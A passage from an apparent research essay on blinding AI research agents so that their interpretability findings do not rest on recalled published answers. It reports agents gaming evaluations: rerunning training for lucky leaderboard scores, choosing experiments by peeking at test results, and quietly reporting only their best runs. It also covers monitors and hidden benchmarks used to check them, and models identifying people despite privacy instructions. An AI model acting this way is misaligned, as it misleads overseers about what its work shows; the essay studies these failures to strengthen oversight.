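where k is the number of possible answers. Random guessing now gives 0 for any k, and with two answers the formula is the same as Bang's. With six answers, the 12 correct, 4 wrong and 4 unsure agents would score 0.56. *On the measurement of blinding in randomized, controlled trials* also extends Bang's index to any number of groups.

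The correction still assumes that an agent with no information would choose each answer equally often. Such an agent would probably say IOI, because it is the best-known circuit. The team can measure this tendency by collecting guesses from sessions that have seen no data, and can use the success rate of those guesses as the baseline.

### Why a renamed task gets a lower score

To tell whether recognition changed the finding, the team has to compare blinded with unblinded results, because even a perfect measure of recognition wouldn't show this. Many studies of language models attribute any fall in the score to lost recall. In October 2026, Bisharat and colleagues tested this interpretation on TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system such as a database should behave. A program called a model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach, looking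 for errors.

Bisharat and colleagues asked language models to write TLA+ specifications from English descriptions of systems, in 111 tasks. Human-written specifications for all the tasks were on public websites, so the models may have learned them in training. The researchers gave every variable, constant and property a random new name, changed the descriptions to match, and used the model checker to confirm that the renamed specifications still worked. Each model attempted each version of a task five times.

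Renaming cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 28.3% to 18.2%, and GPT-5's from 9.2% to 7.0%. On the usual interpretation, about a third of Opus 4.8's score came from memory.

Most of the fall came from the grading. The model checker looks up properties by their exact names, and 78 tasks required at least one name that the description never mentioned. For example, one task required a property called "TypeOK", which a model can guess because TLA+ authors use it all the time. No model could guess its replacement, "Octvcq". On these 78 tasks, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 11.3% to zero. On the other 33, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, which could be due to chance.

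Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behaviour, checking whether each specification allowed the same sequences of states as the original, whatever the names. This worked for 90 tasks. Opus 4.8's success rate was 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with the new ones, a fall of 3.1 points (interval −0.9 to 7.3). GPT-5 scored 10.9% with both. The new grader also had faults, such as rejecting some answers that encoded a value differently. Even if it wrongly rejected every answer that only the old grader accepted, Opus 4.8's fall would be 5.1 points, about half the 10.4-point fall under the old grader on the same tasks.

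A judge of interpretability findings could make the same mistake by crediting the phrase "name mover" but not an accurate description in other words. Blinded agents would then score lower even if the unblinded agents had remembered nothing.

### Separating recall from the cost of the disguise

A disguise can also make a task harder for a model that remembers nothing about it. To measure this, Bisharat and colleagues split the 111 tasks into two halves and fine-tuned two copies of the same open model, one on each half, so every task was familiar to one copy and unfamiliar to the other. They did this for both Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B.

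On unfamiliar tasks, graded by behaviour, renaming lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points (interval 2.0 to 8.4) and Gemma's by 1.3 points (−2.0 to 4.9). Bisharat and colleagues conclude that memory played no part in these falls. This may be slightly too strong, because although the copies were not fine-tuned on these tasks, the public files could have been in either model's original training data.

If renaming costs the same on both kinds of task, then

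fall on familiar tasks = lost recall + cost of new names

fall on unfamiliar tasks = cost of new names

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the lost recall:

lost recall = (original − renamed, familiar) − (original − renamed, unfamiliar)

Bisharat and colleagues calculated this difference in differences for each task and averaged it, getting 3.3 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma. Both intervals just included zero, so the effect of memory on correctness was too small to establish with 90 tasks.

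Bisharat and colleagues did detect memory with a more sensitive measure, the average log-probability per token that each copy assigned to the exact text of the human-written specification. Training on a task raised Qwen's average by 0.34 with the original names and by 0.18 with the new ones. Renaming removed only about half of the memory, so an agent whose score doesn't fall under blinding may still remember the task.

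The same calculation applies to an interpretability agent. In an invented example, the agent explains components from published and unpublished circuits, with and without a disguise, and a judge marks each explanation right or wrong.

| Circuits | Unblinded | Blinded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The difference in differences is 25 − 10 = 15 points. A team that tested only familiar circuits would have attributed all 25 points to recall, although 10 of them probably arose because the disguise made the task harder.

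The estimate combines four uncertain percentages, so it needs a lot of data. With 40 independent explanations behind each percentage, the 95% interval would run from about −14 to 44 points. Narrowing it to 5 to 25 points would take about 360 explanations for each percentage.

It also depends on the disguise making both kinds of circuit harder by the same amount. Bisharat and colleagues could rely on this because the same tasks were familiar to one copy of the model and unfamiliar to the other. A newly built circuit may be simpler than the IOI circuit, or so hard that the agent fails even without the disguise, in which case the disguise can't lower its score. Nobody seems to have tried it, but with an open model, a team could follow their design by building new circuits and fine-tuning one copy of the agent's model on descriptions of half of them and another copy on descriptions of the rest.

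*Anonymization and Information Loss* separates familiar from unfamiliar material by date. GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of company calls and estimated the chance that the company's credit rating would fall. It did better with the original text than with masked text, even for calls held after its training data ended, whose outcomes it couldn't have memorized. The original text's advantage was not significantly larger for earlier calls, so the masking seems to have removed useful information but little or no help from memory. For instance, 10,000 redundancies may mean something different at a failing retailer than at a profitable technology company. About 40% of the loss in performance arose because the model used different evidence when the text was masked, and the other 60% because it interpreted the same passages differently.

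### Other renaming studies

Several studies found drops like Opus 4.8's first result and attributed them to memory. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in computer programs and asked language models to predict the programs' output. The names don't affect the output, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. *RepoReasoner* (2026) rewrote programs with different inputs and outputs, and all five models it tested did worse. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, fell from 66.6% to 58.8%.

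The strongest evidence for Le and colleagues' explanation is that the larger fall was on competition programs, whose variable names are typically only about two characters long, so renaming them removes little meaning. But some of Le and colleagues' replacement names were strings of nearly identical characters, which would make any program harder to follow. Neither study measured the fall on programs the models couldn't have seen, so the results can't separate the effect of recall from the difficulty added by the changes.

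*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether models' wrong answers came from memory. The researchers took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects, replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, and asked questions that could be answered from the new passages. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. If the models had been reciting from memory, their wrong answers should often have matched the facts about the real subject, but they rarely did. Familiarity with the real subjects seems to have helped in some less direct way, or the invented names may just have been harder to work with.

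An interpretability team can check a blinded agent's mistakes for signs of recall. If the agent gives the published answer when its target has a different mechanism, it has probably recalled that answer, whereas mistakes unrelated to the published answer suggest confusion.

In one study, scrambling names had little measured effect on a model's performance. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, had a language model suggest readable names for the variables in programs reconstructed from machine code. Asjad wrote 20 of the programs for the study and kept them unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised them, but its suggestions were still better than chance. Scrambling the placeholder names, so that a reader could no longer follow a value from one line to the next, changed the improvement in naming by only 0.001 on a similarity scale, with an interval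 from −0.026 to 0.026. The placeholders were labels such as "iVar1", so there was less meaning to lose than in Bisharat and colleagues' tasks. The model may have inferred the names from the remaining arithmetic and loops, without recalling anything.

Asjad also found that an earlier version of the scrambling, which was supposed to remove the links between lines, had left them all intact because it renamed each variable consistently. The corrected version preserved 28% of the links, about what chance would produce. A team that disguises a circuit should similarly measure what its disguise has removed before interpreting the results.

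### Varying the name and the content separately

A disguise usually changes several things at once, so a fall in the score doesn't show which clue mattered. A factorial design can show this by testing every combination of two or more changes. For head 9.9, the team could run the task four ways, with the model's name and the head number either shown or hidden, and with either the original sentences about Mary and John or new ones with the same structure.

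A team can run the agent in four ways, with the names shown or hidden and the sentences original or new. If the agent fails to give the published answer only when the names are hidden and the sentences are new, either clue was enough by itself. A team that had hidden the names in one experiment and changed the sentences in another would have seen no fall in either, and might have concluded that the agent wasn't using recall. If the agent gives the published answer only when it sees the head number, it depends on that number. If it succeeds in all four runs, its experiments may have been sufficient, or it may have recognised the structure of the sentences. New sentences can also be harder in themselves, so the team has to repeat the four runs on unfamiliar circuits before it can attribute a fall to recall.

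An even more direct test would be to tell the agent, falsely, that it is studying a different head in the same circuit, such as one that steers attention away from the repeated name. If the agent then reports the named head's published role, its conclusion came from the label. Gilder and Heerey similarly separated belief from treatment by letting experimenters believe that participants had received a prime they hadn't.

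### The runs a study needs

At a minimum, a study that wants to attribute a difference to recall needs the following:

| Runs | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Recall probes on the published circuits and an invented one | Whether the model has an answer to remember |
| Unblinded runs on familiar circuits, repeated | Performance with every clue, and ordinary variation between runs |
| Blinded runs on familiar circuits, repeated | The total effect of the disguise |
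| Unblinded and blinded runs on unfamiliar circuits, repeated | The cost of the disguise without recall |
| Guesses after every run, from sessions that stop early, and from sessions with no data | Whether and when the agent recognised the task |

The repeated unblinded runs are easy to leave out, as Cuccarese did when comparing gene rankings. Without them, a team can't tell whether the blind or ordinary variation between runs changed the findings.

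A single repetition may not be enough to measure the noise. When Asjad reran the whole experiment on identical inputs, every conclusion stayed the same, but the smallest detectable effect was 44% larger. Five runs of each kind per circuit, the number Bisharat and colleagues used for each task, would be a reasonable start. With six familiar and six unfamiliar circuits, that makes 120 runs, not counting the probes.

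More repetitions would give a better estimate for those 12 circuits, but they wouldn't show whether the result applies to others. Bisharat and colleagues therefore treated the task as the unit of analysis and averaged the five attempts at each task before calculating their intervals. An interpretability team would have far fewer units, since Haklay and colleagues' study covered only six published circuits. The team can build as many unfamiliar circuits as it likes, but the only quick way to add familiar ones is to make new circuits familiar by training a model on them.

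## What can blinding not prevent, and what else is needed?

An agent that doesn't know which circuit it is studying can still run a hundred analyses and report the most striking one. It can also explain a result only after seeing it, make a lucky guess, or match an answer key that is itself wrong. These problems don't depend on knowing the task's identity, so they need other safeguards.

### Reporting the best of many analyses

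In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. Each system had to learn a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues had invented the task, so neither system could recall a published answer.

The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments and score them to decide which to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each project, ranked by their results on training and validation data, and reversed the test results so that the worst experiment had the best test result. A sound system would ignore test data when choosing an experiment, because they exist to check the final choice once. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of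 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Hiding the test results from the part of the system that does the scoring would fix this fault, but a reader would still not know how many analyses an agent had discarded. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Logs help somewhat. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for selective reporting in a set of projects, half of which contained it. The model was right in 53.5% of cases from the paper alone and in 70% with the logs and code.

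The m-value, which Miao and colleagues proposed in July 2026, measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give such an extreme result. An m-value holds the data fixed and asks how often another sound analysis would:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

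The m-value doubles the smaller share, as a two-sided p-value does, because a result can be extreme in either direction. If reported results were random draws from the possible analyses, 5% of them would have one below 0.05.

Nobody can list every sound analysis, so Miao and colleagues use agents to produce a large sample, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration survey, they added 20 agents with a neutral prompt to the 40 with opposing prompts. They kept every model the agents fitted, not just the ones the agents chose to report. Of more than 6,000 models, 4,392 passed the methodological review. The sample cost about $100, and anyone can compare any number of reported results with it.

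The middle 95% of these analyses ran from a strongly significant negative effect (z = −5.3) to a significant positive one (z = 2.9). Measured in estimates rather than z-scores, that range was about 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's confidence interval. For this question, the choice of analysis mattered more than the sampling error that researchers normally report.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams, and 13.5% fell below 0.05. One anti-immigration analysis had a z of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so only about 66 of the 4,392 agent analyses were at least as negative. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agent analyses.

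The excess is consistent with selective reporting but doesn't prove it. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the extreme results. A result with a small m-value may also be right, since the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a problem properly. The reference sample also depends on the prompts and the agent software. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with Codex, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the analyses, though even two samples that each flagged 13.5% at random would agree on about 77%.

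An interpretability team could do the same for a numerical claim, such as how much disabling head 9.9 lowers the probability of the right name. Each agent would choose its own sentences and its own way of disabling the head. The agents would have to be blinded, because if they all remembered the 2022 paper, their results might cluster around its answer, and an honest result that differed would look like an outlier.

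### Explanations written after the result

An agent that has seen a result can usually find a reason why it was predictable. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a set-up that prevents some of this. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training.

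Before training, the agent had to write a short paper on its method, with the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The software then froze the text and later posted it beside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale once it knew what had worked. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

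The frozen paper does less to constrain how the agent interprets the result. The published example predicts that a method will carry over to unfamiliar questions, but doesn't say what score would count as failure. Without a decision rule, as with Claude Code's verdicts on the immigration hypothesis, an agent can call a mixed result a success. For a circuit study, the frozen document should also state the hypothesis and the results that would count against it.

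Chen and colleagues combined the frozen papers with a hidden benchmark. They told the agents which public benchmarks would determine their score, because human researchers know what they are trying to improve, but did not show them the test questions. The hidden benchmark, which the agents could not identify from their instructions, measured whether the improvement carried over. Its data belonged to a separate user account, and the agents had no permission to read it. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

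The blinding was partial, and an agent could sometimes guess what the hidden benchmark was. For power-seeking, for example, it consisted of different games from one of the public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also used results on the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading method to test further, so they relied on a separate conversational audit for the final check.

Neither safeguard stops an agent from repeating a run in the hope of a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, and in 26 of these the agent had retrained the same model to try for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard. Picking the best of many methods also inflates the winner's score, even when the agent doesn't cheat. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation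 of one point, the top scorer would appear about 2.6 points better than it was. A fresh measurement of the winner removes this inflation, as long as nobody uses the new score to pick another winner.

### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan in advance, normally works because the data don't exist yet. It works less well when a language model produces the data, since a researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired result and only then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes that researchers develop the procedure on current models, then register the prompts, settings, statistical test and a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterwards.

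Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated (there should be none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (about half the time). They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies, and counted a combination as a "hack" if it gave at least 3% on the first question or at least 53% on the second. The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the review question and 32 of 44 for the calorie question. In the run they had preregistered, 6 of 7 hacks failed.

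Many of the diary hacks were probably luck. With 100 pairs of days, guessing by coin toss would reach the 53% limit about three times in ten. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable diary runs (24%) reached it. After a successful hack, the next model reached it in 12 of 44 cases (27%). Searching for a favourable prompt therefore gained the researcher almost nothing on the next model, as Thomas and colleagues intended. But a false positive remained about as likely as for a prompt picked at random, so the protocol also needs a stricter statistical test.

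Waiting for a new model without first committing to a plan wouldn't help, because the researcher could search again on that model. Four of the six models released after the preregistration still gave at least one false result. A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, which is a weakness of all preregistration. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days in the period studied.

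In interpretability research, this protocol can conflict with blinding. Using a newer agent can fairly test whether a procedure was tuned to the old one, but the newer agent may have learned the published circuit, or even the preregistration, in training. A team could instead keep the same agent and change the target model. For example, it could predict that the next open model from a certain company will have attention heads that copy names, and predict how large their effect will be.

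### Good guesses and doubtful answer keys

A blinded agent can still make an informed guess, as Haklay and colleagues warn. Comparing it with sessions that can't run experiments shows how much of the remaining gap the experiments close:

contribution of experiments = (score with experiments − score without) ÷ (100% − score without)

Suppose, for example, that an agent scores 80% with experiments and 60% without. The experiments' contribution is then 50%, because they close half the gap between 60% and a perfect score. The team can also ask for answers that are harder to guess, such as the amount of attention that head 9.9 will put on each name in a sentence the agent has not tested.

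Both scores assume that the answer key is right. The published description of head 2.6 in Pythia-160M shows that it may not be, so Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. It rests on the idea that if two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that determine where the heads look (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what they copy (OV). The distance between two heads is

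distance = ½ × (√JSD after exchanging KQ + √JSD after exchanging OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the model's predictions for the next word before and after the exchange, and is zero if they are identical. Haklay and colleagues measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They then used the distances to grade an agent's grouping of the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance from the rest of its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b, so a score near 1 means a tight, well-separated group and a negative score means the head fits better in another group. The table shows average scores for the five tasks they tested.

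| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, so the measure detects something real. But their best score was only 0.21, and on the coloured-objects task they did no better than the one-shot version. On four tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was Pythia-160M, the model with the doubtful head. These results can't show whether the published groups are wrong there or the measure doesn't work well on that model.

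The measure also scores only the grouping, so an agent that put all the name movers together but described them wrongly would lose no points. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept, and for now it is more useful for finding answer keys that need checking than for replacing them.

### Experiments that could refute the claim

Language models may favour positive findings whatever the subject. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and unsolved question from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked them for hypotheses. Human authors proposed that an effect was absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. For 90.6% of the papers that proposed an absent effect, none of the models did. When models judged ideas, they also rated almost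 all of them as fairly good, while human experts gave weak ideas low marks.

Bao and colleagues suspect that the models rarely propose negative hypotheses because they learned from the scientific literature, where negative results are scarce. If so, hiding the name of a gene or an attention head won't remove this tendency. However, a model that rarely proposes negative hypotheses won't necessarily misreport negative results, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluation wrote two papers about negative results.

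Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that an agent's main job should be to look for ways in which a claim could fail. When a programming agent makes a mistake, a failed test usually exposes it. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no such check, and more analysis mostly produces more explanations that fit the data. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so took time. Since agents can now run these checks almost as easily as the original analysis, Fa and Culjak think every claim should come with a serious attempt to refute it.

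Their demonstration is weaker than their argument. They told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a health survey and another to find none, and both succeeded. The first estimated that depression scores were 0.0045 points lower for each extra unit of vitamin D. The second estimated that they were 0.0005 points higher, with an interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060. That interval includes the first estimate, so the two analyses don't contradict each other. The second agent had found a less precise analysis and reported no evidence of a link.

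Publishing the code wouldn't settle such a case. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that code and results don't show whether an experiment could have refuted the hypothesis. For example, if an agent changes the method, the dataset and a setting at once, it can't attribute an improvement to the method.

POPPER, a system from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), has agents design one refutation test after another. It converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, and multiplies the e-values together. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many tests the agent runs. The agent can therefore decide after each test whether to run another without inflating the error rate. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER did about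 as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But it works only with existing databases, and it can pass a false claim when a test finds a real association that isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

Interpretability agents are better placed, because they can run new experiments on the target. The agent that studied head 9.9 concluded that the head picks out the recipient of an action, while Wang and colleagues concluded that it copies the name that isn't repeated. In most of the standard sentences, both descriptions predict that the head attends to the same name. But in "When Mary and John went to the store, John took a drink from", Mary is the unrepeated name and also the giver, not the recipient. If the head still attends to her, the agent's description is wrong, or at least too narrow, and if it doesn't, the published description is doubtful.

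The team should write down what each description predicts before running the test, then use the measurement to decide between them. Asking a model to be harsh is not a substitute, because when Balani and Panda's model was asked to be harsh, it expressed doubt about even a real effect.

### What blinding costs

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful information names carry. They gave five language models a few rows from each of 20 scientific datasets and asked them to predict a number in new rows, with and without the real column names. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

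The real column names raised the median R² by 0.343 with five example rows, but by only 0.04 with 100. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046 with five rows, so the models were using what the names meant. The real names also helped on the six datasets released after the models' training data ended, which suggests that the gain came from general knowledge rather than recall.

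Prior knowledge has the most influence when there is little evidence. That is when blinding does the most to prevent a wrong expectation from deciding the answer, but also when the agent loses the most from it. In further tests, Ma and colleagues added examples that contradicted the names, and the predictions gradually moved towards the examples. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments should therefore lose less from blinding, but it also needs it less.

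It is hard to predict how much blinding will lower performance on a new task. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) compared results on several benchmarks before and after removing names and similar details. Scores dropped a lot on one benchmark with long texts and many names, but hardly at all on another with similar texts. Neither the number of names nor text length explained the difference.

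Blinding could hurt an agent's performance more when it designs experiments than when it predicts a number in a table. An agent that doesn't know it is studying language may not think of changing the verb. It may also miss errors that an informed researcher would catch. For example, a blinded agent that measured a 60% success rate for GPT-2 Small on the standard IOI sentences might try to explain the result, while an agent that knew how reliably the model completes those sentences would suspect a faulty tool.

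Disguises may stop working as agents improve. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) asked models to identify real people from 822 invented interviews based on public information about those people. Three open models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web. After names and similar details were removed from a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with false ones halved the average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

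There is far more information online about people than about attention heads, so these percentages don't carry over to circuits. The study also doesn't track models over time, but in EvalDetectBench the newest models recognised tests better than their predecessors. If that trend continues, designers will have to remove more and more detail to keep an agent blind, and the drawbacks of blinding will grow.

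Telling the agent not to use what it recognises is a poor alternative. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect people's privacy, the models gave far fewer names, but in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model's search had already found it.

### Releasing information in stages

Much of this cost comes from keeping the agent blind throughout. A team could instead withhold information only until the agent has committed to an answer, as forensic examiners do with a suspect's profile. For head 9.9, the stages might look like this:

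| Stage | What the agent receives | What it must record before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readings in which codes replace the words | A description of the head, and what would refute it |
| 2 | The sentences, and tools for testing new ones | A revised description, with the experiment behind each change |
| 3 | The model's name, and the layer and number of the head | Any errors this reveals, and how the head fits into the circuit |
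| 4 | The published papers | An explanation of each disagreement |

The record shows which information led the agent to change its description. If the description changes at stage 2 because of a new experiment, that is ordinary research. If it changes at stage 3 to match the 2022 paper, and the agent can't name an experiment that supports the change, recall is the likely reason.

No study seems to have tested revealing a task's identity to research agents in stages and having them explain any change in their answers. The closest published procedure is Cuccarese's, but its blinded and named sessions are separate, so the agent never has to explain why the names changed its answer. Khan and colleagues delay giving the list of roles, which amounts to a single stage.

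The first stage works only if the disguise does, so staging doesn't solve the problem of agents that can identify the task from very few clues. Committing early could also make an agent defend a bad first idea, as Anthropic's single auditing agents tended to do. Starting a fresh session at each stage and asking the agent to criticise the earlier record might reduce this. To check, a team could give some agents all the information at the start and compare their final descriptions with those of staged agents, using synthetic targets for which the right answer is known.

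### Tasks to leave unblinded

Blinding makes sense when the goal is to judge what the evidence shows by itself, as in measuring an agent's ability, comparing two conditions or grading a finding, but much less sense when the agent should use everything already known. An agent reviewing the literature has to know the subject, and one replicating a study has to know which study. An agent looking for promising hypotheses can also work with full information, as long as someone tests those hypotheses separately.

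A safety audit before a model's release is a harder case. If missing a dangerous fault would be much worse than a false alarm, the first auditor should have every available clue, including the model's name, its training data and the faults of earlier versions. A second auditor, who doesn't know which models the first one flagged, can then examine those models alongside controls. This takes longer, but the first auditor won't miss a fault because of blinding.

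An agent should also know the purpose of work that could do harm. If it sees only "component K" and "variable 7", it can't object to a dangerous project or warn anyone about it. This matters even though refusals to help with safety research, like those in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, can be a nuisance. If a team has a good reason to hide the purpose, someone who knows it should review the work before the agent starts.
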